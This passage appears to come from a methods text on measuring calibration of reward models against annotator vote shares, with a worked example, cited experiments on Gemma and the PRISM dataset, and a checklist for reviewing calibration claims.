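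Suppose half of the pairs split 90–10 and the other half 10–90, which makes the spread 0.16. A predictor that always gives 50% has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its error is 0.16. A perfect predictor also has no miscalibration, but its resolution of 0.16 cancels the spread, leaving an error of 0. Pairwise calibration error combines all three terms, so it distinguishes the two predictors.

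The choice of measure can change which model looks better. In experiments by Li and colleagues, an untrained Gemma model with rescaled confidence had a lower grouped error than the same model trained on single votes (0.083 compared with 0.088), but the trained model had the lower squared error.

Splitting the data by person tests whether a model works for people who did not supply its training data, which splitting by prompt alone cannot do. *PEBS* (2026), which calibrates reward models for individual annotators, splits the PRISM dataset this way. Its reward model was trained on data from 1,113 people and predicted 64% of choices correctly for 278 others.

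A reader of a paper that claims calibration should look for the following:

- The mean squared error against vote shares, with the number of labels per pair and an estimate of the noise they add. A grouped measure or agreement with the majority is not enough.
- Test prompts and, where the paper makes claims about a wider population, test annotators that are absent from the training data.
- A comparison with a constant 50%, with a single function and its reverse under fitted weights, and with a single model that outputs probabilities.
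- Confirmation that the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and that the predicted shares come from the functions' votes, not from sigmoid values.
- Error bars that treat pairs from one prompt, and labels from one person, as related, along with the number of ensembles tried on the test set.
- If the paper claims that the functions represent different viewpoints, a comparison with functions that differ only in their random starting points.
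- Separate errors for the topics or groups that matter, with enough test prompts for each.
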